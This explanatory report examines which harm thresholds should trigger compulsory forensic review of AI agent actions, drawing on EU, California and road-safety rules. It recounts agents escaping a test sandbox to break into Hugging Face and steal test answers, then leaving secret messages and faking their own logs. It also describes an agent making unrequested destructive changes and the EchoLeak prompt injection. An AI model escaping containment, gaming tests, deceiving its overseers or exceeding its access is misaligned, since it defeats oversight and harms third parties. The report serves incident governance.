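# Which severity thresholds should trigger mandatory forensic review of AI agent actions

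## What a forensic review of an AI agent needs, and why a trigger is needed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code and accounts. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent asked to repair a program or book a trip keeps working, often with nobody watching, and its actions change things outside the conversation, such as files, bank balances and other people's computers. A forensic review examines preserved logs and systems to establish what an agent did and why. It is an open question which events should make such a review compulsory, and the answer depends a good deal on which records reviewers need and how long those records last.

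### How one request becomes a long chain of actions

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which produces text. Developers wrap the model in scaffolding, which is code that assembles its instructions, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop. The model receives a task, some rules and a list of tools. It writes out some reasoning and requests a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The scaffolding runs the tool, and the result or error message becomes part of the next input. This repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost. Some runs take a handful of calls and others take thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents that the main agent starts for part of the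 job.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a small accident from 2024. Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to a desktop computer on his local network, whose address he did not know, and walked away. The agent went on to make system changes that nobody had requested, and the computer became unusable. Nobody could work out from the one-sentence request and the broken computer alone which step did the damage or why the agent took it.

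In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about security incidents after consulting 23 experts from universities and industry. They argue that a report should describe an agent incident as a trajectory, meaning the sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and effects that led to the bad state.

Repeating an agent's run is a poor substitute for a record of the original. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) compared copies of the disk from before and after each action by OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. The same request did not always leave the same traces, even when they held fixed every variable they could control. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks.

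### Three kinds of cause, and the EchoLeak case

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes rather than a single culprit. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

- System factors are choices in development and design: the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding.
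- Contextual factors belong to the particular use. The task may be vague, a tool may be faulty or have far more access than the job needs, or a web page may contain false information.
- Cognitive errors are breakdowns in what the agent does with its inputs. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly among possible actions, or carry out a sound choice incorrectly. The label describes visible faults in behaviour and assumes nothing about a human-like mind.

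Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, and they arise from system and contextual factors. Distinguishing these causes matters because each kind calls for a different fix, often by a different company.

Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and files. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot could pass confidential data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. This technique, called prompt injection, plants commands in material that the agent should treat only as data. The security firm Aim Security reported the flaw, and Microsoft patched it and classed it as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited it in a real attack, according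 to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

Public information allows only a rough diagnosis. On the system side, the scaffolding caught neither the malicious input nor the outgoing data. The context was an inbox that strangers could write to and Copilot could read. The cognitive error is unclear, because Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden command from a genuine request, or it may have identified the command as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning text to decide between these explanations. Investigators would also need the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences to judge whether the patch was adequate.

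### What an activity log holds

An activity log records an agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls, results and outputs, with times and identifiers. Ezell and colleagues recommend a log for every component, since a filter or scaffolding can fail as easily as the model. They also match each part of the log to the kinds of cause it can help identify.

| Part of the log | What an investigator can learn from it | Kind of cause |
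|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Which standing instructions applied | System |
| User prompt | What the person asked for, and how clearly | Contextual |
| External information (web pages, emails, files) | Whether false data or planted commands reached the agent | Contextual |
| Scaffolding records | Whether a filter, parser or safety check failed | System |
| Reasoning text | How the agent interpreted the task and which options it considered | All three |
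| Responses and actions | What the agent did, with which tool and in what order | All three |
| Times, identifiers, location | How records from different components fit together | All three |

Besides the log, investigators need the exact model version, the system's change history, and details of the tools, including their state before and after the agent used them.

Pustozerova and colleagues ask for more, because an attacker may have worked through parts of the agent that an ordinary log misses. They want a record of everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory, since someone can plant a false entry there long before it has any effect. They also want the origin and version of outside data, and the full chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task to the agent that acted. The record should include the identity and access credentials behind each tool call,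 because an agent may act with a user's permissions or its own. Where several agents work together, it should also include their messages to each other, the protocols that coordinate them and the trust boundaries between them.

Several of their items cover both the agent's design and the event itself. Investigators should know which tools and sub-agents the design made available and which ones the agent used. They should also know how much autonomy the agent was designed to have and how much it had during the event, because a company may have designed it to ask before publishing code while a user authorised it to act continuously without asking. The review will take a different course if a person approved the code that exposed private data than if no person saw it.

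Some of these records are stronger evidence than others. A tool log can establish what the agent submitted and what came back, but the agent's explanation is evidence only of what the agent said. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) draws this distinction for an automated money transfer. In OpenClaw, each tool call carries an identifier that links it to its result, and a call that appears in the runtime log but not in the session transcript can be a sign of tampering. Reasoning text is weaker evidence. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries of the reasoning and withhold the full text. They also cite studies in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. An investigator can use reasoning text to decide where to look, but should check it against the recorded actions.

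### Who holds the records, and how long they last

Usually no single party has all of this. The developer builds the model or agent, and the deployer, which may be the same company, puts it to use and often holds part of the logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the deployer can in principle see everything that goes into and out of the agent, though it may choose not to store it. A tool provider, such as a flight-booking site, sees only the requests that reach its own service. Users know which accounts they gave the agent access to and what software was on their machines.

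*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show how this division affects an investigation. A financial firm's agent, built on another company's model, steers clients toward a fraudulent product for several weeks and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer, which has the model's internals and training data, traces the steering to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has prompts, tool records and policy checks, and reaches a medium-confidence account of what happened in its own deployment. An outside regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm provides. It can show that the agent misbehaved systematically but not why, and it learns that the developer has since updated the model. The paper concludes more generally that the party an incident harms first often cannot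 get the evidence that best explains it.

This gets worse with time because some of the evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how fast it is lost. The chips' working memory goes first, followed by the assembled context, which is the full text given to the model at a given step. That text is usually lost when the request ends unless someone has arranged to log it. Model weights and training data last longest, and the developer usually holds them.

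Software and companies also delete records on a schedule. OpenClaw deletes runtime log files more than 24 hours old when it starts up, and its register of sub-agents may drop an entry an hour after creating it. Its session transcripts are harder to lose, because the program renames the file instead of erasing it when a user deletes a session.

Anthropic generally deletes prompts and outputs sent through its API within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Customers can also arrange zero data retention, under which Anthropic stores neither after returning the response. For its most capable models, Anthropic requires the 30-day period and allows zero retention only with express authorisation, according to *API and data retention*. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it deletes these models' data automatically after 30 days unless its safety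 systems have flagged the data or the law requires the company to keep it. Those systems look for misuse, so they may not flag an agent that wipes its own customer's database by mistake. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. OpenAI also keeps the logs on its compliance platform for 30 days, and business customers who want them for longer must download them.

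Customers may have copies of their own, but the only full record of an incident may sit with the company whose agent caused it. Longer minimum retention periods help only up to a point. Pustozerova and colleagues note that even the six months in the EU's AI Act may run out before anyone recognises an attack that built up in small steps. An investigator who arrives after the records are deleted may find little evidence beyond the damage itself.

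### Preserving, reporting and investigating

Investigating an incident involves at least three decisions, though people often speak of it as one. These decisions differ in urgency and in the resources they require.

Preserving means stopping the routine deletion of records about an event, through an order or rule called a preservation hold. The logs can stay where they are, and nobody outside the company has to read them. Reporting means notifying an authority or adding the event to a database. Ezell and colleagues would have a report include the model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and a redacted log or its non-sensitive parts. Investigating means opening the fuller records to work out the causes, which may require access to the model itself so that experts can re-create the event. Of the three, investigating takes the most skilled labour and exposes the most private material.

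Pustozerova and colleagues likewise separate the evidence a company logs from the information it discloses, partly because an attacker might provoke an incident just to force the company's secrets into the resulting report.

Only preservation has a hard deadline, because nobody can reverse a deletion. An authority can open an investigation months late if the records still exist, and it can lift an unnecessary hold.

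### Why a trigger, and which one

Nobody can review every run of every agent. If no rule determines which runs are reviewed, the companies involved choose, and Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders. A trigger is a stated condition that makes preservation, reporting or investigation compulsory, which takes part of that choice away from the companies. A threshold is the level of harm, or of some other measured quantity, at which a trigger fires. If a law required an investigation whenever an agent caused a financial loss above $100,000, the loss would be the trigger and $100,000 would be the threshold.

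Here, an incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. The OECD's similar definition covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a hazard. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Microsoft said no attacker had used EchoLeak, so it counts as a hazard or near miss.

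A trigger does not have to refer to harm. A proxy trigger uses an easily observed fact that tends to accompany severity. A conduct trigger is based on what the agent did, whether or not harm followed. How often any trigger fires depends on the base rate, which is the share of all agent runs in which the relevant kind of event occurs. A trigger's precision is the share of flagged events that prove to be real.

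There are five competing positions on what the rule should be. The narrowest would require review only after someone has shown that an agent caused harm of a set severity. A second would replace severity with a simple observable fact, like the tow-away criterion in crash data, which counts a crash if a vehicle had to be towed from the scene. A third, the conduct trigger, would require review of certain dangerous acts, such as entering a system without permission, even if they caused no damage. A fourth, broader scheme would have companies report many events, including near misses, and let investigators choose which to examine. The fifth would set a low threshold for keeping logs and a higher one for investigating them.

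## Proven harm as the trigger

The narrowest of the five positions requires a review only once an AI agent has done serious harm. Most of the AI incident laws passed so far lean toward this position. In California this was a deliberate choice. A September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly lists an amendment to the state's AI safety bill that narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm".

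### Why a legislator might wait for harm

A company needs to know when the law applies to it. Deaths, injuries and financial losses are fairly easy to establish, but it is harder to establish whether an agent was deceptive or how close it came to causing a disaster. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that current laws cover too little, but also says that "deception" and "loss of control" are hard to define and prove. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists the distinction between a realised incident and a near miss among the field's unsolved problems. A rule that applies only after harm has occurred mostly avoids the need to make that distinction.

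Limiting compulsion to serious harm also reduces the burden of reporting. Agents make many mistakes, most of them minor, and every compulsory report takes up time at the company and at the agency that reads it. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's reports, told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The limit also keeps early rules narrow, which matters because there is a risk of regulating too soon. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes a dilemma in which early rules may lock in ineffective policies and late ones leave people exposed.

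Harm is also what most people want governments to prevent. A forensic review opens private records, and the state has a much better reason to open them when someone has been injured or a business ruined than when a log contains a suspicious line. People outside the company can often see harm, so the rule does not depend entirely on the company's monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

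### The EU's "serious incident"

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report these incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

| Harm | Latest time to report |
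|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

A reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm is enough to require a provider to report it. As adopted in 2024, Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate after reporting. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause. Article 73 is therefore one of the few AI rules under which a report leads to something like a forensic review, although the provider carries it out.

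The definition leaves out near misses, and some of its terms are hard to apply. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that developers have no measurable standard for "serious" harm to health. The fundamental-rights branch is harder still to apply, because before a company could use it, someone would have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one and find signs of infringement in data the developer can see. This removes much of the legal certainty that a harm trigger is supposed to offer.

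Three other articles deal with logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Pustozerova and colleagues note that none of these provisions prescribes log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation between agents. A company could therefore comply and still lack the records needed to explain what its agent did.

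Much of this has been postponed. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Pustozerova and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. The logging articles are in the postponed chapter, but Article 73 is not, and Pustozerova and colleagues say it has applied since 2 August 2026.

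Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026), however, records the monitoring requirement for high-risk systems as in force with a grace period, so it is unclear how much anyone has to report yet. If Pustozerova and colleagues are right, a provider could be required to report an incident to the authorities more than a year before having to keep the logs needed to explain it.

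Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents separately, to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Commitment 9 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets out how to meet the Act's duty to report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting, and they note that the Code recognises that companies cannot reconstruct an incident from hindsight alone. The Code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody is killed or injured.

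### California's "critical safety incident"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

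- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

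A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

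One injured person meets the threshold in a case of weight theft or loss of control, though commentators often apply the large numbers to the whole law. The reporting duty is in the Business and Professions Code, and its test for weight theft mentions only death and bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues quote a test for weight theft that also includes property damage, but they cite section 1107, which belongs to the Labor Code's provisions on reports by employees.

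Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form has to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Office must review the report, but the reporting section does not require it to investigate the incident or require the developer to preserve its logs. SB 53's trigger therefore does not by itself lead to a forensic review.

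Other states have copied California's definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act tied safety incidents to a "critical harm" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act uses California's definition instead. Arnold and Llerena found the same definition in Illinois's SB 315.

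### The first public test of SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, in an isolated test environment without internet access. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

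Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, which left only the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena went through its elements in July. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this one tested hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The last element was the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in to steal test answers does not obviously demonstrate a materially increased risk of mass death or billion-dollar losses.

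Evidence on the first of these points came in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the hack. Mission Local reports that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks much more like deception of the developer, and it became public after Snow had told legislators that the event fell short of the reporting threshold. It might not have changed the answer, given the catastrophic-risk element, but it suggests that a company may need the results of an investigation to know whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena object to the law because, to apply its test, a company must already have the information that reporting is supposed to produce.

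The number of reports companies have filed under SB 53 is not public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

### DORA's lower, countable harms

A harm trigger does not have to be this high or this hard to apply. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms. Gomez and colleagues give four of its thresholds:

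- more than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients, affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- two or more EU member states affected;
- a financial impact above €100,000.

A firm can check most of these figures within a day or so, without deciding whether a model was deceptive or a fundamental right was infringed. DORA also requires firms to add together incidents that share a root cause. SB 53 has no such provision, and its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident". This matters for agents because one faulty instruction can cause the same error many times, with each error too small to report on its own.

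Incidents can be added together only after somebody has identified their common cause, at least provisionally, and with an agent this may require the logs that a review would examine. The duty to add them together also falls on each financial firm, which sees only its own incidents. If an agent made one small error at each of a thousand firms, its developer would be better placed than any of them to notice.

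### One deletion under each rule

Suppose an online broker in Germany has 500,000 clients there and in Austria, and uses an agent to clean up its customer database. The agent runs on an American company's frontier model. The agent deletes the records of 120,000 clients. The broker needs 30 hours and €250,000 to restore the records and its service, and nobody is hurt.

| Rule | Who would have to report | Does the deletion qualify? |
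|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Probably not, since tidying a database is not a listed high-risk use |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer of the model, if it signed | Doubtful; it depends on whether the loss counts as serious harm to property or an infringement of rights |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developer of the model | No |
| DORA | The broker | Almost certainly, since the event exceeds all four figures |

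The result under the AI Act could change if the same agent also scored clients' credit, which is a high-risk use. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the loss of the records might infringe an obligation that protects it. The provider would then have 15 days to report. It would also have to work out which obligation the agent had infringed, a problem that Gomez and colleagues describe.

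The loss is thousands of times too small to meet SB 53's threshold, though the records may qualify as property because the statute includes intangible property. The deception clause would not apply even if the agent had assured the broker that every record was intact, because it covers deception of the model's developer, and the broker is only a customer.

Now suppose the agent had deleted 40,000 records on each of three nights because of the same faulty instruction, with short outages and small repair bills. Each deletion would affect 8% of clients, below DORA's client threshold. Together they would affect 120,000 clients and exceed the threshold. The outcome under the other rules would not change.

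### Compromise without harm

The main objection to waiting for proven harm is that a dangerous event can end, or pass out of sight, before anyone has suffered a loss that the law recognises. If the broker's agent had copied an administrator's password to an outside server, the records would still be there the next morning and the broker might have lost nothing yet. Gomez and colleagues argue that authorities should hear of an event before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the eventual damage. Theft of a model's weights can meet all three conditions. The developer sees the theft, but any attack the thief later makes with the model happens elsewhere.

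High thresholds also miss harm that has already happened. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall below California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. This example comes from their reading of the law, not from their stress test of escalation criteria against ten incidents.

Defenders of the narrow trigger reasonably reply that AI incident law can concentrate on catastrophes because security and privacy law already cover break-ins and lost data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental loss of personal data can be a breach that a firm must report to its data-protection authority within 72 hours, so the broker would probably have to report the loss whatever the AI Act required. California also requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED points out.

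The reply works best when there is a known victim whose personal data is at risk. But breach laws generally put the duty on the company that suffered the breach, which may know little about the agent. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source. Hugging Face could notify an authority that an autonomous agent had broken in, but OpenAI had the records of why the agent did so. Some escapes have no such victim. KQED reports that another unreleased OpenAI model got out of its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, which need not involve anyone's personal data.

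Authorities can also investigate without a special trigger, and California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. So far, OpenAI has largely set the terms of the outside review. Mission Local reports that the company limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They still learned a great deal, but a compulsory review would probably cover those questions too.

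Support for the narrow trigger has since weakened, including at OpenAI. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which refers to dozens of recent escapes from testing environments. Both are proposals, and SB 53's four categories remain the law.

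## A simple observable trigger, modelled on the tow-away rule

Most harm thresholds in AI law are harder to check than DORA's count of affected clients. US road-safety agencies face a similar difficulty with crashes. How badly someone is hurt may be unclear for days and drivers may dispute who was at fault, but anyone at the scene can see whether a vehicle was towed away. Since the 1970s, federal agencies have used the tow-away criterion to help decide which crashes to study, record or report. For AI agents, the equivalent might be an event such as restoring a database from a backup.

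### Towing in crash research

*The Effect of Using a 'Towaway' Threshold in Studying Traffic Accidents* (Dutt and Reinfurt, 1979) names two early federal studies that used the tow-away criterion to select vehicles: the Restraint Systems Evaluation Program and the National Crash Severity Study. Dutt and Reinfurt wrote the paper for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which was adopting the same criterion for a permanent national sample and wanted to know what biases it would introduce.

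The current version of that sample is the Crash Investigation Sampling System, in which trained teams investigate a selection of police-reported crashes. In about 2.8 million US crashes in 2024, at least one passenger vehicle was towed, according to NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025). At least one occupant had a serious or worse injury in 2.5% of these crashes. The worst injury was minor or moderate in 25.0%, and nobody was hurt in 55.4%. In the rest, investigators could not determine whether anyone was hurt or how badly.

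Towing alone is therefore a weak sign of serious injury. Researchers can accept this because towing only makes a crash eligible for study. In 2024 the teams investigated 5,290 crashes, about one in 540 of those eligible, and they sampled more heavily from crashes with newer vehicles and worse injuries. A law that required a forensic review after every equivalent event involving an AI agent would rely on its proxy much more heavily than crash researchers rely on towing.

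### Why towing is a convenient marker

When a tow truck removes a vehicle from a crash, people with no stake in the outcome see it, and some of them record it. The police officer fills in a form and the towing company sends a bill. In the 1970s, officers in New York recorded on the crash form whether a tow truck had removed the vehicle, while officers in North Carolina recorded whether it could still be driven. Dutt and Reinfurt treated the two measures as equivalent. An officer can record either one without deciding who was at fault or estimating the cost of repairs.

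The test also saves work. By the late 1990s, some police departments were so short of money that they no longer reported crashes with only property damage unless a vehicle needed towing. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) paper *Effects of a Towaway Reporting Threshold on Crash Analysis Results* examines how this would affect the data, using 424,121 crashes in four states. Counting only crashes with a towed vehicle, an injury or a death would have kept 51.7% of them, and requiring an injury or death would have kept 33.7%.

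Crash rates also became easier to compare between states. On two-lane urban roads, the highest state rate was 2.6 times the lowest when every reported crash counted, but 1.5 times under the tow-away rule. Some of the original gap probably arose because some states recorded minor crashes more readily than others. AI companies also differ in how closely they watch their agents, so a trigger based on a plain external fact might make their reports easier to compare too.

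Injury is a harder test to apply, even though it is closer to what regulators care about. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, has had to issue guidance that a case does not meet its definition of an accident if the person discovers the injury only after leaving the scene. FMCSA's *Accident Reporting* (2025) proposes a new definition of "medical treatment" for the same rule.

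The tow-away rule also needs some interpretation. NHTSA's older sample counted a vehicle only if it was towed because of disabling damage, so somebody had to judge the reason for the tow. The current sample counts vehicles towed for any reason, which is simpler but includes cars that could have been driven away.

### The register that trucking companies keep

FHWA's *Accident Recordkeeping Requirements* (1995) defines an accident as an event involving a commercial vehicle on a public road that results in at least one of these:

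- a death;
- an injury for which someone immediately receives medical treatment away from the scene;
- disabling damage to a vehicle, so that a tow truck or another vehicle has to take it away.

The definition has hardly changed since, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2021) shows. Until 1993 companies had to notify the government of accidents that met it. Since then they have instead kept a register with a short entry for each one and copies of any reports that insurers or authorities required. FHWA estimated that about 87,000 accidents a year met the definition and considered the burden minimal, because companies already had the information.

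When a vehicle is towed from an accident, this rule requires the company to keep a record but does not start an investigation. Officials can check the register against state crash data to find accidents the company left out. That check works only because the police record the same accidents independently. A similar proxy for AI agents would lose much of its value if the only evidence of it were in the files of the company under review.

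### The Standing General Order on automated vehicles

The closest precedent for AI agents is an order from NHTSA to named companies that make or operate vehicles with driving automation. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed at the same time but requires a human driver to pay attention throughout.

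NHTSA issued the order in June 2021. At first, a tow-away or an air-bag deployment required a report within one day for both kinds of technology, though NHTSA had announced a plan to allow five days (NHTSA, 2021). In August 2021, the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (NHTSA, 2021) moved the reports to a new website but kept the same criteria. The second amendment introduced the five-day deadline in April 2023, a change that the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) called the most significant for companies with automated driving systems. Crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist still required a report within one day.

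The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. It gave all the serious crashes a five-day deadline and stopped treating a tow-away as sufficient for Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these requirements:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, air-bag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
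| Tow-away, with none of the results above | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | Report by the 15th of the next month if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object | No report |

The earlier version required companies to report every crash involving an automated driving system. Now a company no longer has to report a crash in which another driver bumps its stationary car and only scratches the paint.

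NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that towing is treated differently because an automated driving system has greater control over the vehicle. If the same reasoning applies to agents, having to restore a database might be enough to trigger a review of an agent that works without approval, while a review of an agent that asks a person before each change might require a more serious result.

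Such a rule would depend on labelling each system's level of autonomy correctly, which has been a problem even for cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. Agents would be harder to classify because a user can change how much freedom an agent has from task to task.

Under the order, a crash counts if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the automation contributed. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash, which includes unverified complaints, lawsuits and media reports, so the company cannot wait to finish its own investigation before reporting. Companies may still learn of some crashes late or never, particularly those involving privately owned Level 2 cars that send little data back.

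NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because it forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's follow-up often began several days later. Companies also tended to phone immediately about the most notable crashes. The agency still wants the first report within five days, partly because valuable information might otherwise be lost.

In spring 2026 NHTSA considered 14 public comments, decided to keep the order in its current form and sought approval to collect the reports for another three years. It expects companies to file 9,574 reports a year, including updates, and to spend 19,208 hours a year on them, down from an estimated 31,319 under the previous version. This drop of nearly 40% reflects several changes, including the end of duplicate reports and empty monthly reports. NHTSA gives no separate figure for the tow-away reports that Level 2 companies no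 longer file.

The order requires only enough information for NHTSA to choose which crashes to pursue. Before any full investigation begins, NHTSA expects an analyst to spend about 15 minutes each on three-quarters of the reports and about two hours each on the rest.

### How an event data recorder decides what to save

Tow-away rules work after a crash, when somebody fills in a form. An event data recorder, which most cars carry, preserves evidence automatically. It works in four steps:

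1. While the car is moving, the recorder holds the most recent seconds of data, such as speed, throttle and braking, in temporary memory. New readings replace the oldest.
2. An event occurs if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or if an air bag or another restraint that cannot be reset deploys. The speed test applies to forward and backward motion, and also to sideways motion in cars that record it.
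3. The recorder copies the data to permanent memory. A capacitor supplies the power in case the crash has cut off the battery.
4. If an air bag deployed, the recorder locks the data against overwriting. Records of lesser events have less protection. When the memory is full, the manufacturer may let a new event replace an older one or leave the new one unrecorded, according to the text of the rule on CustomsMobile.

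The speed threshold is lower than the severity needed to deploy an air bag, so a recorder saves data from many crashes that turn out to be minor.

A recorder must also save enough data from before a crash to show its cause. The original federal rule of 2006 required five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) describes later research at Virginia Tech, which found that this was often too short. The recorder missed the moment when the driver began to steer away in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. The team then used recordings of ordinary driving to measure how long drivers' actions before a crash last, and concluded that 20 seconds would cover 90% of cases.

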